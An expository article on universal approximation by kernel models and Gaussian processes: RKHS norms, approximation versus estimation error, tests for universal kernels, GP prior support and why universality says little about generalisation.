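# Universal approximation by Gaussian process and kernel models, and what it leaves open about generalisation

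## Kernel models, Gaussian processes and two different questions about them

A kernel model predicts the output at a new input by comparing that input with the training inputs. A function called the kernel scores each comparison, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores. Gaussian process regression (called kriging in geostatistics), kernel ridge regression, smoothing splines and support vector machines all work this way.

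Many kernel models are universal approximators, meaning that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired. Neural networks have the same property and are better known for it. In the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2023) remarks that the slogan "neural networks can do anything" is just as true of Gaussian kernels, but that it settles little about learning. A fitting procedure selects a function using only the available data, such as a hundred noisy measurements, so it may not find the closest function the model can represent. How good the selected function is depends on factors that universal approximation does not cover.

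### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x′) of two inputs with one further property: for any finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Equivalently, the n × n kernel matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is always positive semi-definite. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describe a kernel informally as a measure of similarity. The Gaussian kernel is the easiest case to picture:

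k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ sets how fast. At distance ℓ the score is 0.61, at 2ℓ it is 0.14 and at 3ℓ about 0.01. (Other names for the same kernel are squared exponential and RBF. Some authors, Kanagawa and colleagues among them, write γ² where the formula above has 2ℓ², so their length parameter is larger by a factor of √2.)

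The Gaussian kernel is infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption about the world. The Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that makes the smoothness finite and adjustable. Writing r for the distance ‖x − x′‖, the common members of the family are:

- ν = 1/2: exp(−r/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 has a kink at r = 0. As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel converges to the Gaussian kernel.

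Every kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. To build it, fix one argument of the kernel at a point x and regard what remains, k(·, x), as a function: for the Gaussian kernel, a bump centred at x. The RKHS consists of all finite weighted sums of such functions, f = Σᵢ cᵢk(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of those sums. The inner product of two bumps k(·, x) and k(·, x′) is simply k(x, x′), so the squared RKHS norm of a finite sum is

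‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

It follows that f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), the "reproducing" property that gives the space its name. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖·√k(x, x). With the Gaussian kernel the last factor is 1, so two functions that are close in RKHS norm are at least as close at every point. But two functions can be very close at every point and still be far apart in RKHS norm, and much of what follows depends on this asymmetry.

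The norm is easiest to understand when there are only finitely many inputs, which is where *A Primer on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Manton and Amblard, 2014) starts. A function on n points is a list f of n numbers, the kernel is an n × n matrix K, and if K is invertible the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f. Suppose there are two points, and a function is 1 at one and 0 at the other. With a Gaussian kernel of length-scale 1, its squared norm is 1/(1 − k²), where k is the kernel's value between the two points. This is 1.58 when the points are a distance 1 apart and about 100 when they are 0.1 apart. The norm is larger in the second case because the function drops from 1 to 0 over a tenth of the distance. On the whole real line, the same figures are the smallest squared norms of any RKHS function that takes those two values at the points.

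So the RKHS norm grows with both the size of a function and its roughness. For Matérn kernels, Kanagawa and colleagues show that when ν + d/2 is a whole number, where d is the number of input dimensions, the squared norm is within constant factors of the sum of the average squared sizes of all derivatives up to order ν + d/2.

### Two routes to one prediction

Suppose the data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each yᵢ is the value of an unknown function f₀ at xᵢ plus some noise. Kernel ridge regression looks through the RKHS for the function that minimises

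Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

The first term rewards fitting the labels and the second penalises a large norm, with λ > 0 setting the exchange rate. The search covers an infinite-dimensional space, but the answer is always a combination of the n bumps centred at the training inputs. The reason is short. Split any candidate f into a combination of those bumps and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every training input, so it does nothing for the fit, while it does add to the norm. The minimiser therefore has no remainder. Solving for the n weights gives

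f̂(x) = kₓᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where y is the vector of labels and kₓ is the vector of scores k(x, x₁), …, k(x, xₙ).

A Gaussian process (GP) is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. *Finite and infinite basis GPs* (Ge, 2025) constructs a GP with a Gaussian kernel by placing a Gaussian bump at every point of the line, giving each bump an independent random height, and adding them all up, suitably scaled.

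A GP serves as a prior, a statement of which functions are plausible before any data arrive. Take the prior mean to be zero and the noise to be independent and Gaussian with variance σ². The unknown value at x and the n labels are then jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others yields a posterior with

mean m(x) = kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

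The posterior mean equals the ridge prediction at every input when the penalty λ equals the noise variance σ². Kanagawa and colleagues, who trace this equivalence to work by Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970, write the condition as λ = σ²/n because they average the squared errors, while the formula above sums them.

The kernel model and the GP make the same prediction but do not share every assumption. If the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the GP prior lies outside it with probability one because the function is slightly too rough, whereas the posterior mean always lies inside. A question about what a GP can represent can therefore be about either the RKHS or the random functions drawn from the prior.

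### An example with two data points

Let the kernel be Gaussian with ℓ = 1 and the noise variance 0.1. There are two measurements, y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 0 at x = 1. The score between the two inputs is e^(−1/2) = 0.607, so K + σ²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it, and its determinant is 1.21 − 0.368 = 0.842. Inverting the matrix and multiplying by the labels gives the weights 1.1/0.842 = 1.306 and −0.607/0.842 = −0.720. The posterior mean, which is also the ridge prediction with λ = 0.1, is

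m(x) = 1.306·exp(−x²/2) − 0.720·exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.087 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.614 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

The curve misses both labels slightly because of the penalty. Its RKHS norm is 1.04. With zero noise variance, it would pass through both points exactly and its norm would rise to 1.26. Just past the second point, the curve continues its downward trend and dips below zero. By x = 5, both bumps have died away, and the mean and variance have returned to their prior values of zero and one. The calculation uses no information about f₀ near x = 5.

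### Two ways of measuring closeness

Universal approximation uses the sup-norm distance between two functions f and g, ‖f − g‖∞, which is the largest absolute difference between them anywhere on the domain. Prediction problems mostly use the average squared error E[(f(X) − g(X))²], where X is a random input from the distribution that generates the data.

A small sup-norm distance is a stronger property than a small average squared difference. If two functions never differ by more than ε, their average squared difference is at most ε² under any input distribution. But a small average squared difference does not bound the sup-norm distance. Let g be zero on the interval from 0 to 1, and let f be zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and base width w. The sup-norm distance is 1 however thin the spike. If the inputs are uniform on the interval, the average squared difference is w/3,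 which is only 0.001 for a spike of width 0.003. If the spike instead has height h and width 1/h³, the sup-norm distance goes to infinity as h grows, while the average squared difference goes to zero.

Random samples can miss a narrow spike for the same reason. A hundred uniform random inputs all miss the spike of width 0.003 with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. The measurements then contain no trace of it, so no method could tell f from g. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. A forecaster whose future inputs come from the same distribution as the past ones will rarely land on the spike. An engineer who needs a worst-case bound, or who uses the model on inputs from a different distribution, might land on it every time.

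### Approximation and estimation

The approximation question is whether some function in the class is close to f₀. The separate estimation question is whether the procedure selects such a function when given n noisy examples.

In the two-point example, suppose f₀ passes near both measurements and later climbs to 1 at x = 5. The Gaussian kernel is universal, so some finite sum of bumps, including some near x = 5, stays within 0.01 of f₀ from 0 to 5. The fitted function has bumps only at 0 and 1, so it is wrong by 1 at x = 5. The same kernel can therefore approximate f₀ closely and still give a poor estimate of it from the two measurements.

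The standard setting for making this precise is the one that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, lay out. An unknown, unchanging distribution generates the training pairs independently, and new pairs come from the same distribution. The test error of a predictor, which they call its risk, is its expected loss on a new pair, while the training error is the average loss on the training pairs. (They define good generalisation as a small gap between these two numbers. A predictor that is equally bad on both passes that test, so the more useful sense of the word, and the usual one in practice, is a low test error.)

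With squared loss, let f₀(x) be the average label at input x, let σ² be the average variance of the labels around it, and let F be the class of functions under consideration. The test error of a fitted function f̂ splits into three parts:

test error = σ² + A + E

A = the smallest value of E[(f(X) − f₀(X))²] that functions f in F can reach or approach

E = E[(f̂(X) − f₀(X))²] − A

Here σ² is noise that no predictor can remove. A is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the predictor to F. The remainder E is the estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample to choose a function in F. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) credits this decomposition to Barron in 1994. It resembles the more familiar one into bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the two are not the same. Bias compares f₀ with the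 average of the fitted functions over many samples, whereas approximation error compares it with the best function in F, which the procedure might never select, whatever the sample.

Universality concerns only A. If F is the whole RKHS of a universal kernel and f₀ is continuous, A is zero, but E can still be arbitrarily large.

However, taking the whole RKHS as the class makes the approximation term misleadingly small. Sutherland instead uses the ball of functions with RKHS norm at most B and bounds its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random ±1 labels. Bounds on estimation error grow with this complexity. For the Gaussian kernel, the complexity bound is B/√n for n examples, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 examples when B = 10 and a million when B = 100. The whole RKHS of a universal kernel contains functions that match any pattern of signs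 on any finite set of distinct inputs, along with every multiple of those functions. Its complexity is therefore infinite, and this kind of argument gives no bound on the estimation error.

Restricting the class to a ball of radius B makes estimation tractable but reintroduces the approximation error A. If f₀ belongs to the RKHS, a large enough finite B reduces A to zero. If f₀ is continuous but outside the RKHS, every finite B may leave some error, and reducing it requires functions with ever larger norms.

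The ridge penalty acts much like a limit on the norm, and its effect can count as approximation error or estimation error, depending on the function class. If the penalty stays fixed relative to the average squared error, the fitted function is a shrunken version of the target even with unlimited data. When the class is a ball in the RKHS, most of that shortfall is approximation error. When the class is the whole RKHS, the shortfall counts as estimation error, even though more data would not remove it. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* treats this component separately, as algorithmic error. A claim that a kernel method has "zero approximation error" is therefore hard to interpret unless the class is specified.

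### Three meanings of "universal"

The word has at least three technical meanings in this literature, and two of them often occur in the same theorem.

A universal kernel is a continuous kernel on a compact domain (closed and bounded, for ordinary numerical inputs) whose RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close in sup norm to any continuous function on that domain. Steinwart (2001) introduced the name in *On the Influence of the Kernel on the Consistency*, a study of support vector machines, which are classifiers that fit a function in an RKHS and predict a class from its sign. Universality in this sense depends only on the kernel, not on the data, noise or fitting procedure.

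A learning procedure is consistent for a given distribution if its test error converges to the lowest achievable value as the sample grows, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution. *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* (Steinwart, 2005) describes universal consistency as the ability to "asymptotically learn in every classification task". Both meanings of "universal" appear in *Support Vector Machines Are Universally Consistent* (Steinwart, 2002), which proves that a standard type of support vector machine is universally consistent if the kernel is universal and the regularisation parameter follows a suitable schedule. The second condition does not concern the kernel's richness. For regression, the consistency theorem in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) also requires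 that the labels not have too heavy a tail. Mixing even a tiny share of a badly heavy-tailed distribution into a well-behaved one can destroy consistency.

Gaussian universality comes from random-matrix theory and is unrelated to function approximation. It concerns linear models on many features, where the number of examples grows with the number of features. The claim is that replacing the real feature vectors with Gaussian random vectors of the same mean and covariance leaves the limiting training and test errors unchanged. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, list settings where this is proven, including kernel ridge regression on a sphere, and then show a case where it fails. They trained models on random nonlinear features of 50-dimensional inputs. The Gaussian replacement predicted the test error correctly when the target was a random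 polynomial, but not when the target depended on a single direction in the input space and either the training loss or the test loss was something other than squared error.

Even within random-matrix work, the term "Gaussian universality" is used loosely. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) note that it has "several inequivalent" meanings and separate three of them: the error matches the error under the Gaussian replacement, the model's output on a new input is Gaussian, or the fitted parameters are Gaussian. In their experiment with two-peaked features, the error matched under squared loss although the outputs were visibly not Gaussian, and the match broke down once they mixed in absolute-error loss. For features with infinite variance, a Gaussian is the wrong reference. *Asymptotic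 Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) finds that these features form a separate class, where the limiting error depends on how heavy the tails are and not on a mean and variance.

Kernel ridge regression uses squared loss, for which the Gaussian replacement worked in both sets of experiments. This makes the replacement useful for calculating average test error from a kernel's eigenvalues, the weights the kernel gives to different patterns in the data. But a kernel can be universal in Steinwart's sense whether or not the replacement works for it, and the replacement can work perfectly for a model that can approximate only a few kinds of function.

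## Which kernels can approximate every continuous function

Most commonly used kernels are universal, including the Gaussian kernel at every length-scale and all the Matérn kernels. Polynomial kernels are not universal. There are two standard ways to prove that a kernel is universal. One constructs the approximating functions from polynomials, and the other rules out any obstacle to the approximation.

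### Steinwart's proof

Steinwart proved in 2001 that the Gaussian kernel is universal, meaning that its RKHS comes arbitrarily close in sup norm to every continuous function on a compact domain. His proof works with features. A feature map turns each input x into a list of numbers Φ₁(x), Φ₂(x), …, possibly an infinite list, such that

k(x, y) = Φ₁(x)Φ₁(y) + Φ₂(x)Φ₂(y) + …

A kernel has many feature maps, but they all give the same RKHS. For a map with features Φ₁, Φ₂, …, the RKHS consists of the functions w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … whose squared weights have a finite sum, so it contains every finite weighted sum of features. If these finite sums can approximate every continuous function, the kernel is universal.

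The tool for showing this is the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises the older result that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. Let A be a set of continuous functions on a compact metric space (a compact set with a distance between its points), with these properties:

- Sums, products and constant multiples of functions in A also belong to A (in other words, A is an algebra).
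- At every point, some function in A is non-zero.
- For any two distinct points, some function in A takes different values at them.

Then A contains functions arbitrarily close in sup norm to every continuous function.

Steinwart takes A to be the set of all finite weighted sums of features. This set meets the conditions if it is an algebra, k(x, x) > 0 for every x, and distinct inputs have distinct feature lists.

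A large family of kernels passes this test. Let f(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … be a power series with every coefficient positive, and let k(x, y) = f(⟨x, y⟩), where ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product. For one-dimensional inputs, the kernel is the sum of the terms aₙxⁿyⁿ, so its features are √aₙ·xⁿ, and their finite linear combinations are exactly the polynomials. For d-dimensional inputs, expanding (x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d)ⁿ gives every monomial of degree n with a positive coefficient, so the finite linear combinations are the polynomials in d variables. Products of polynomials are polynomials, so A is an algebra. If the series converges for |t| < r, the kernel is universal on every compact subset of the ball ‖x‖² < r. The exponential series has coefficients 1/n! and converges everywhere, so exp(⟨x, y⟩) is universal on every compact set.

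The Gaussian kernel is a rescaled version of this exponential kernel:

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ℓ²) = exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²) · exp(⟨x, y⟩/ℓ²) · exp(−‖y‖²/2ℓ²)

The middle factor is a power series in ⟨x, y⟩ with positive coefficients. The outer factors multiply every feature by the same positive function, exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²), so the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel contains every polynomial multiplied by that function. If f is continuous, so is f(x)·exp(‖x‖²/2ℓ²), and for any ε > 0 some polynomial p is within ε of it. Then p(x)·exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²) lies in the RKHS and is within ε of f, because exp(−‖x‖²/2ℓ²) is at most 1.

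The argument works for any length-scale ℓ. A Gaussian kernel with a length-scale of one kilometre is universal on a domain one metre wide, even though each bump k(·, x) is almost constant there. To approximate a function that varies over a few centimetres, the sum has to combine very large positive and negative multiples of nearly identical bumps, and its RKHS norm is also very large.

### A test that is also necessary

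Steinwart's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the Matérn kernels do not factor in the way the Gaussian kernel does. *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a kernel to approximate every continuous function.

The kernel (1 + xy)² has the features 1, √2·x and x², so its RKHS consists of the quadratics. Every quadratic g satisfies

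−g(0) + 3g(1/3) − 3g(2/3) + g(1) = 0

Now let f be a continuous function that zigzags between 0 and 1, with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 at these four inputs. The same combination of its values is 4. The absolute values of the weights −1, 3, −3 and 1 add up to 8, so if g is within ε of f everywhere, the two combinations differ by at most 8ε. They differ by 4, so ε is at least 1/2. No quadratic approximates f better than the constant 1/2 does.

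The four weights are a simple example of a signed measure, which distributes a finite amount of positive and negative weight over the domain. The integral of a function against the measure is the weighted sum of the function's values. A non-zero signed measure is a cancelling measure for a kernel if every function in the RKHS has integral zero against it. A kernel with a cancelling measure cannot be universal, by the argument just given, because some continuous function has a non-zero integral against the measure and so lies at least a fixed distance from every function in the RKHS.

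Micchelli and colleagues proved the converse, so a kernel is universal on a compact domain exactly when it has no cancelling measure. Their proof combines two standard theorems. The Hahn–Banach theorem implies that if a linear space of continuous functions cannot approximate every continuous function arbitrarily closely, then some non-zero continuous linear functional is zero on the entire space. (A linear functional assigns a number to each function and preserves sums and multiples.) By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional here is integration against a signed measure.

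There is no need to check the functions in the RKHS one by one. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet (2010), in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures*, expressed the condition as a single inequality. A kernel on a compact domain is universal if and only if

∬ k(x, y) dν(x) dν(y) > 0 for every non-zero signed measure ν

This strengthens the definition of a kernel, which requires only that the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative.

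One consequence is that adding any positive multiple of a universal kernel to another continuous kernel makes the result universal, because the double integrals add up. The kernel

(1 + xy)² + 10⁻¹²·exp(−(x − y)²/2)

is therefore universal. With a thousand measurements between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, its predictions are practically the same as those of the quadratic kernel, which is not universal.

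Micchelli and colleagues showed that a kernel is universal if and only if finite sums of its features can approximate every continuous function, whichever feature map one chooses. This includes the features built from the kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues. Only an eigenvalue of zero removes an eigenfunction from this set, so replacing an eigenvalue of 1 with one of 10⁻³⁰ doesn't affect whether the kernel is universal.

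### Stationary kernels and their frequencies

A stationary kernel depends only on the difference x − y. Bochner's theorem identifies the continuous stationary kernels on ordinary d-dimensional space as the mixtures of waves with non-negative weights:

k(x, y) = ∫ cos(ω·(x − y)) dμ(ω)

Here μ is a finite measure that gives each range of frequencies ω its weight. Substituting this into the double integral gives

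∬ k(x, y) dν(x) dν(y) = ∫ |ν̂(ω)|² dμ(ω)

where ν̂ is the Fourier transform of ν. A cancelling measure would need a Fourier transform equal to zero at every frequency in the support of μ. On a bounded domain this is difficult to arrange, because the Fourier transform of ν then has a power series that converges everywhere, and the real zeros of such a function fill no volume unless the function is zero throughout. So if the support of μ has positive volume, the kernel has no cancelling measure and is universal on every compact domain.

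The Gaussian and Matérn kernels both give positive weight to all frequencies, but in very different amounts. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, give formulas for their spectral densities, the weight per unit of frequency. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−ℓ²‖ω‖²/2), and the Matérn density to (2ν/ℓ² + ‖ω‖²)^(−ν−d/2), where ν is the smoothness parameter. In one dimension, the density at ω = 10/ℓ is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its value at zero for the Gaussian kernel and 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. This difference does not affect universality because, as Micchelli and colleagues point out, replacing μ by any other measure with the same support leaves a universal kernel universal.

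Schoenberg proved in 1938 that a continuous function of distance is a kernel in every dimension exactly when it is a mixture of Gaussian kernels with different length-scales, possibly including an infinite one. Micchelli and colleagues showed that every kernel of this type is universal except the constant ones, in which the infinite length-scale has all the weight. This family includes the Matérn kernels and the inverse multiquadric (1 + ‖x − y‖²/ℓ²)^(−β/2) for any β > 0.

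The test is stricter on a circle, where the only possible frequencies are whole numbers. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that a stationary kernel on the circle is universal if and only if every whole-number frequency has positive weight. Waves of different whole-number frequencies are orthogonal over a full circle, so if only frequency 1 is missing, the measure with density cos x is a cancelling measure. The calculation used for the quadratics then shows that every function in the RKHS differs from cos x by at least π/4, about 0.79, somewhere on the circle. On a sphere, polynomial degree takes the place of frequency, and Micchelli and colleagues found that a kernel that depends only on the distance between points is universal exactly when no degree is missing.

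### Kernels that fail

A kernel with finitely many features is never universal on a domain with infinitely many points. Its RKHS has finite dimension, and a finite-dimensional space of functions contains all its limits, so functions in it cannot come arbitrarily close to one outside it. Linear and polynomial kernels are not universal for this reason, and neither is any approximation of a Gaussian kernel that uses a few hundred features.

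The failure can be severe even when the task has no noise. Steinwart showed this for classification with polynomials of degree at most n. He divided the interval from 0 to 1 into many narrow stripes with small gaps between them, and gave the stripes alternating labels. A polynomial of degree n changes sign at most n times, so on most of the interval it predicts the same label for long runs of stripes and is wrong on about half of them. With enough stripes, the error rate of even the best polynomial gets arbitrarily close to one half. For cubics, his construction needs 110 stripes to guarantee an error rate of at least 40 per cent.

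Having infinitely many features is not enough either. Consider a Gaussian kernel on a square that ignores the second coordinate:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x₁ − y₁)²/2ℓ²)

The points (0, 0) and (0, 1) have identical features, so every function in the RKHS takes the same value at both. The function f(x) = x₂ is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, so every function in the RKHS differs from it by at least 1/2 at one of these points. More generally, Steinwart showed that every feature map of a universal kernel sends distinct inputs to distinct features.

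People often give each coordinate its own length-scale and estimate all of them from the data. The kernel that ignores x₂ is the limit as the second length-scale goes to infinity. If the second length-scale is a billion, the kernel is still universal, although on any realistic data set it would be indistinguishable from the kernel that ignores x₂.

Adding kernels for separate coordinates also fails. If a kernel is the sum of a Gaussian kernel in the first coordinate and another in the second, its RKHS contains only functions of the form g(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂). Every such function satisfies g(0, 0) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(1, 1) = 0. For the product x₁x₂, the same combination equals 1. Since it has four terms, each with weight ±1, every function in the RKHS differs from the product by at least 1/4 at one or more of the four points. Multiplying the two kernels instead gives the two-dimensional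 Gaussian kernel, which is universal.

### Unbounded domains

On the whole real line a continuous function can grow without limit or oscillate for ever, so the definition needs adjusting. Sriperumbudur and colleagues compare several versions:

- c-universality is Steinwart's original property, on a compact domain.
- cc-universality allows an unbounded domain but requires approximation only on each compact part of it, with a possibly different approximating function for each part.
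- c₀-universality requires a single function in the RKHS to be close over the entire domain, but only for targets that tend to zero at infinity.

On a compact domain, all these notions of universality are equivalent. On an unbounded domain, c₀-universality is stronger than cc-universality. The Gaussian and Matérn kernels are universal in both senses. The sinc kernel sin(σ(x − y))/(x − y) contains only the frequencies between −σ and σ. It is cc-universal because that range has positive length, but it is not c₀-universal, because a stationary kernel that tends to zero at infinity is c₀-universal if and only if the support of its spectral measure μ includes every frequency.

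Even a c₀-universal kernel cannot approximate some simple functions. Every function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel tends to zero at infinity, so none can approximate the constant function 1 over the whole line with a uniform error below 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues define a stronger property that would cover all bounded continuous functions, but do not pursue it because the functionals involved no longer correspond to ordinary measures.

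Sriperumbudur and colleagues also cite a theorem of Carmeli and co-authors that connects approximation in sup norm and in average squared error. If a kernel is c₀-universal, then for every probability distribution of the inputs, its RKHS contains functions arbitrarily close in average squared error to any function with a finite average square, even a discontinuous one. The approximation error A is therefore zero for any such target when the class is the whole RKHS.

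### Universal and characteristic kernels

Kernels can also be used to compare probability distributions. The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function ∫ k(·, x) dP(x), the average of the bumps k(·, x) centred at points x drawn from P. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With a characteristic kernel, a statistical test based on the RKHS distance between two embeddings can detect any difference between the distributions, given enough data.

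Every universal kernel on a compact domain is characteristic. If two different distributions P and Q had the same embedding, P − Q would be a cancelling measure, and a universal kernel has none. The converse is false because P − Q always has total weight zero, so a characteristic kernel can still have cancelling measures with nonzero total weight. For example, if a kernel on the circle has positive weight on every frequency except zero, its only cancelling measures are nonzero multiples of the uniform measure. None of these is the difference of two distributions, so the kernel is characteristic. But every function in its RKHS averages to zero around the circle, so these functions cannot approximate the constant 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent for some kernels on d-dimensional Euclidean space. A stationary kernel that tends to zero at infinity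 is characteristic there if and only if it is c₀-universal.

### Inputs that are not vectors

The inputs to a kernel model can be histograms, signals, graphs or points on a curved surface. Replacing ‖x − y‖ in the Gaussian formula with another distance often does not work, because the result may not be a kernel. Tanguy (2025), in *Explicit Universal and Approximate-Universal Kernels on Compact Metric Spaces*, cites an example on a complete Riemannian manifold (a space that may be curved). The formula with distances measured along the manifold gives a kernel at every length-scale only if the manifold is flat, with the same distances as ordinary d-dimensional space.

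The usual way round this is to map the inputs continuously into a Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional space with a dot product, without sending two inputs to the same point. A universal kernel on the image then gives a universal kernel on the original inputs. *Universal Kernels on Non-Standard Input Spaces* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2010) uses this approach with Taylor-series kernels. Its special cases include kernels on probability distributions and kernels for signal processing. *On Gaussian kernels on Hilbert spaces and kernels on Hyperbolic spaces* (2020) proves that Gaussian kernels are universal on any Hilbert space, so they also work after such a mapping.

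The 2010 construction assumes that a suitable mapping is available, and Tanguy supplies one for every compact metric space. He chooses a sequence of anchor points that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the space, then represents each input by its distances to all the anchors, with weights that shrink geometrically along the sequence. Two distinct inputs a distance d apart always have different representations, because some anchor lies within d/3 of one and therefore at least 2d/3 from the other.

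A computer can store only finitely many distances, so two inputs may become indistinguishable if they are the same distance from each stored anchor. Tanguy therefore introduces approximate universality, in which the RKHS comes within ε + ρ(f) of each continuous function f, for any ε > 0. The extra error ρ(f) depends on the kernel and on f, and does not disappear as ε goes to zero.

### What a Gaussian process prior can produce

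Suppose that a GP's draws are continuous functions on a compact domain, as they are with Gaussian and Matérn kernels. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors*, prove that the support of the prior is then the closure of the RKHS in sup norm, meaning the RKHS together with all its uniform limits. If the kernel is universal, this closure contains every continuous function, so the prior gives positive probability to every sup-norm ball, however small, around every continuous function.

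The proof starts with a ball around the zero function. Countably many balls of radius ε cover the space of continuous functions, so at least one of them has positive probability. Two independent draws V and W both fall in that ball with positive probability, and they are then less than 2ε apart. But (V − W)/√2 has the same distribution as a single draw, so a single draw is within √2·ε of zero with positive probability. To move the ball from zero to a function h in the RKHS, van der Vaart and van Zanten use the inequality

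P(‖W − h‖∞ < ε) ≥ exp(−‖h‖²/2) · P(‖W‖∞ < ε)

The right-hand side is positive for every h in the RKHS, but it can be extremely small. When h has norm 10, the exponential factor is about 2 × 10⁻²². Any ball around a uniform limit of RKHS functions also has positive probability, because it contains a smaller ball around one of those functions.

The prior rules out functions outside the closure, which follows from the double integral in the test for universality. For a signed measure ν, the weighted sum ∫ W dν of a draw's values is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ∬ k dν dν. If ν is a cancelling measure, the variance is zero, so the sum is zero with probability one. With the kernel (1 + xy)², for instance, −W(0) + 3W(1/3) − 3W(2/3) + W(1) = 0 with probability one. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero, so the posterior still rules out a zigzag, however much data is observed.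 With a universal kernel, the variance is positive for every nonzero ν, so the prior does not fix the value of any such sum.

Another result of van der Vaart and van Zanten explains why the draws themselves, as noted earlier, lie outside an infinite-dimensional RKHS with probability one. Each draw has the form

W = Z₁h₁ + Z₂h₂ + …

where h₁, h₂, … are orthogonal functions of norm 1 that span the RKHS, and Z₁, Z₂, … are independent standard normal variables. If W were in the RKHS, its squared norm would be Z₁² + Z₂² + …, but this sum is infinite with probability one. There is no contradiction with the support theorem. A random number from a normal distribution is almost never rational, and yet there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

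### Fitting every labelling

The RKHS of a universal kernel contains a function whose sign correctly classifies any finite set of distinct inputs, however they are labelled. If each of n distinct inputs is labelled +1 or −1, some continuous function equals the label at every input, and the RKHS contains a function g within 1/2 of that function. The sign of g therefore matches all n labels.

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is therefore infinite for a universal kernel on an infinite domain. Classical Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory needs a finite VC dimension to bound a classifier's test error, so, as Steinwart notes, it does not apply to a support vector machine with a universal kernel. Bounds that depend on the RKHS norm, like the earlier one for a ball of radius B, still apply.

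Steinwart also draws a geometrical conclusion. For a universal kernel, the common textbook picture of a support vector machine, with a line between two clouds of points in a plane, is misleading. The function g can be made as close as desired to ±1 at every training input, so the feature space contains a flat boundary that separates the two classes and lies at almost the same distance from every point. Such a boundary exists for every labelling of the points, whereas any four points in a plane have some labellings that no line can separate.

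A universal kernel can also fit numerical labels exactly. If the measure ν consists of weights cᵢ at finitely many points xᵢ, the inequality for universality becomes Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) > 0 unless all the weights are zero. The kernel matrix K is then invertible for any distinct inputs, and the sum of the bumps at the training inputs, with weights K⁻¹y, passes through every label, even if the labels are pure noise.

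However, a kernel that can fit every finite sample is not necessarily universal. The kernel on the circle that lacks only frequency 1 is a counterexample. Sriperumbudur and colleagues quote a theorem of Menegatto which implies that this kernel's matrices are invertible for any distinct inputs. Its RKHS therefore contains a function that equals cos x at a million chosen points, but that function still differs from cos x by at least about 0.79 somewhere else on the circle.

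### Why universality does not help to choose a kernel

Karvonen and Oates argue that the Gaussian kernel is a poor default, mainly because its predictive variances are too small. They include universality among the likely reasons for the kernel's popularity, but give it little weight when choosing between kernels, "because every commonly used kernel is universal". This is slightly too strong, since linear and polynomial kernels are also common and are not universal, but it is true of the stationary kernels they compare.

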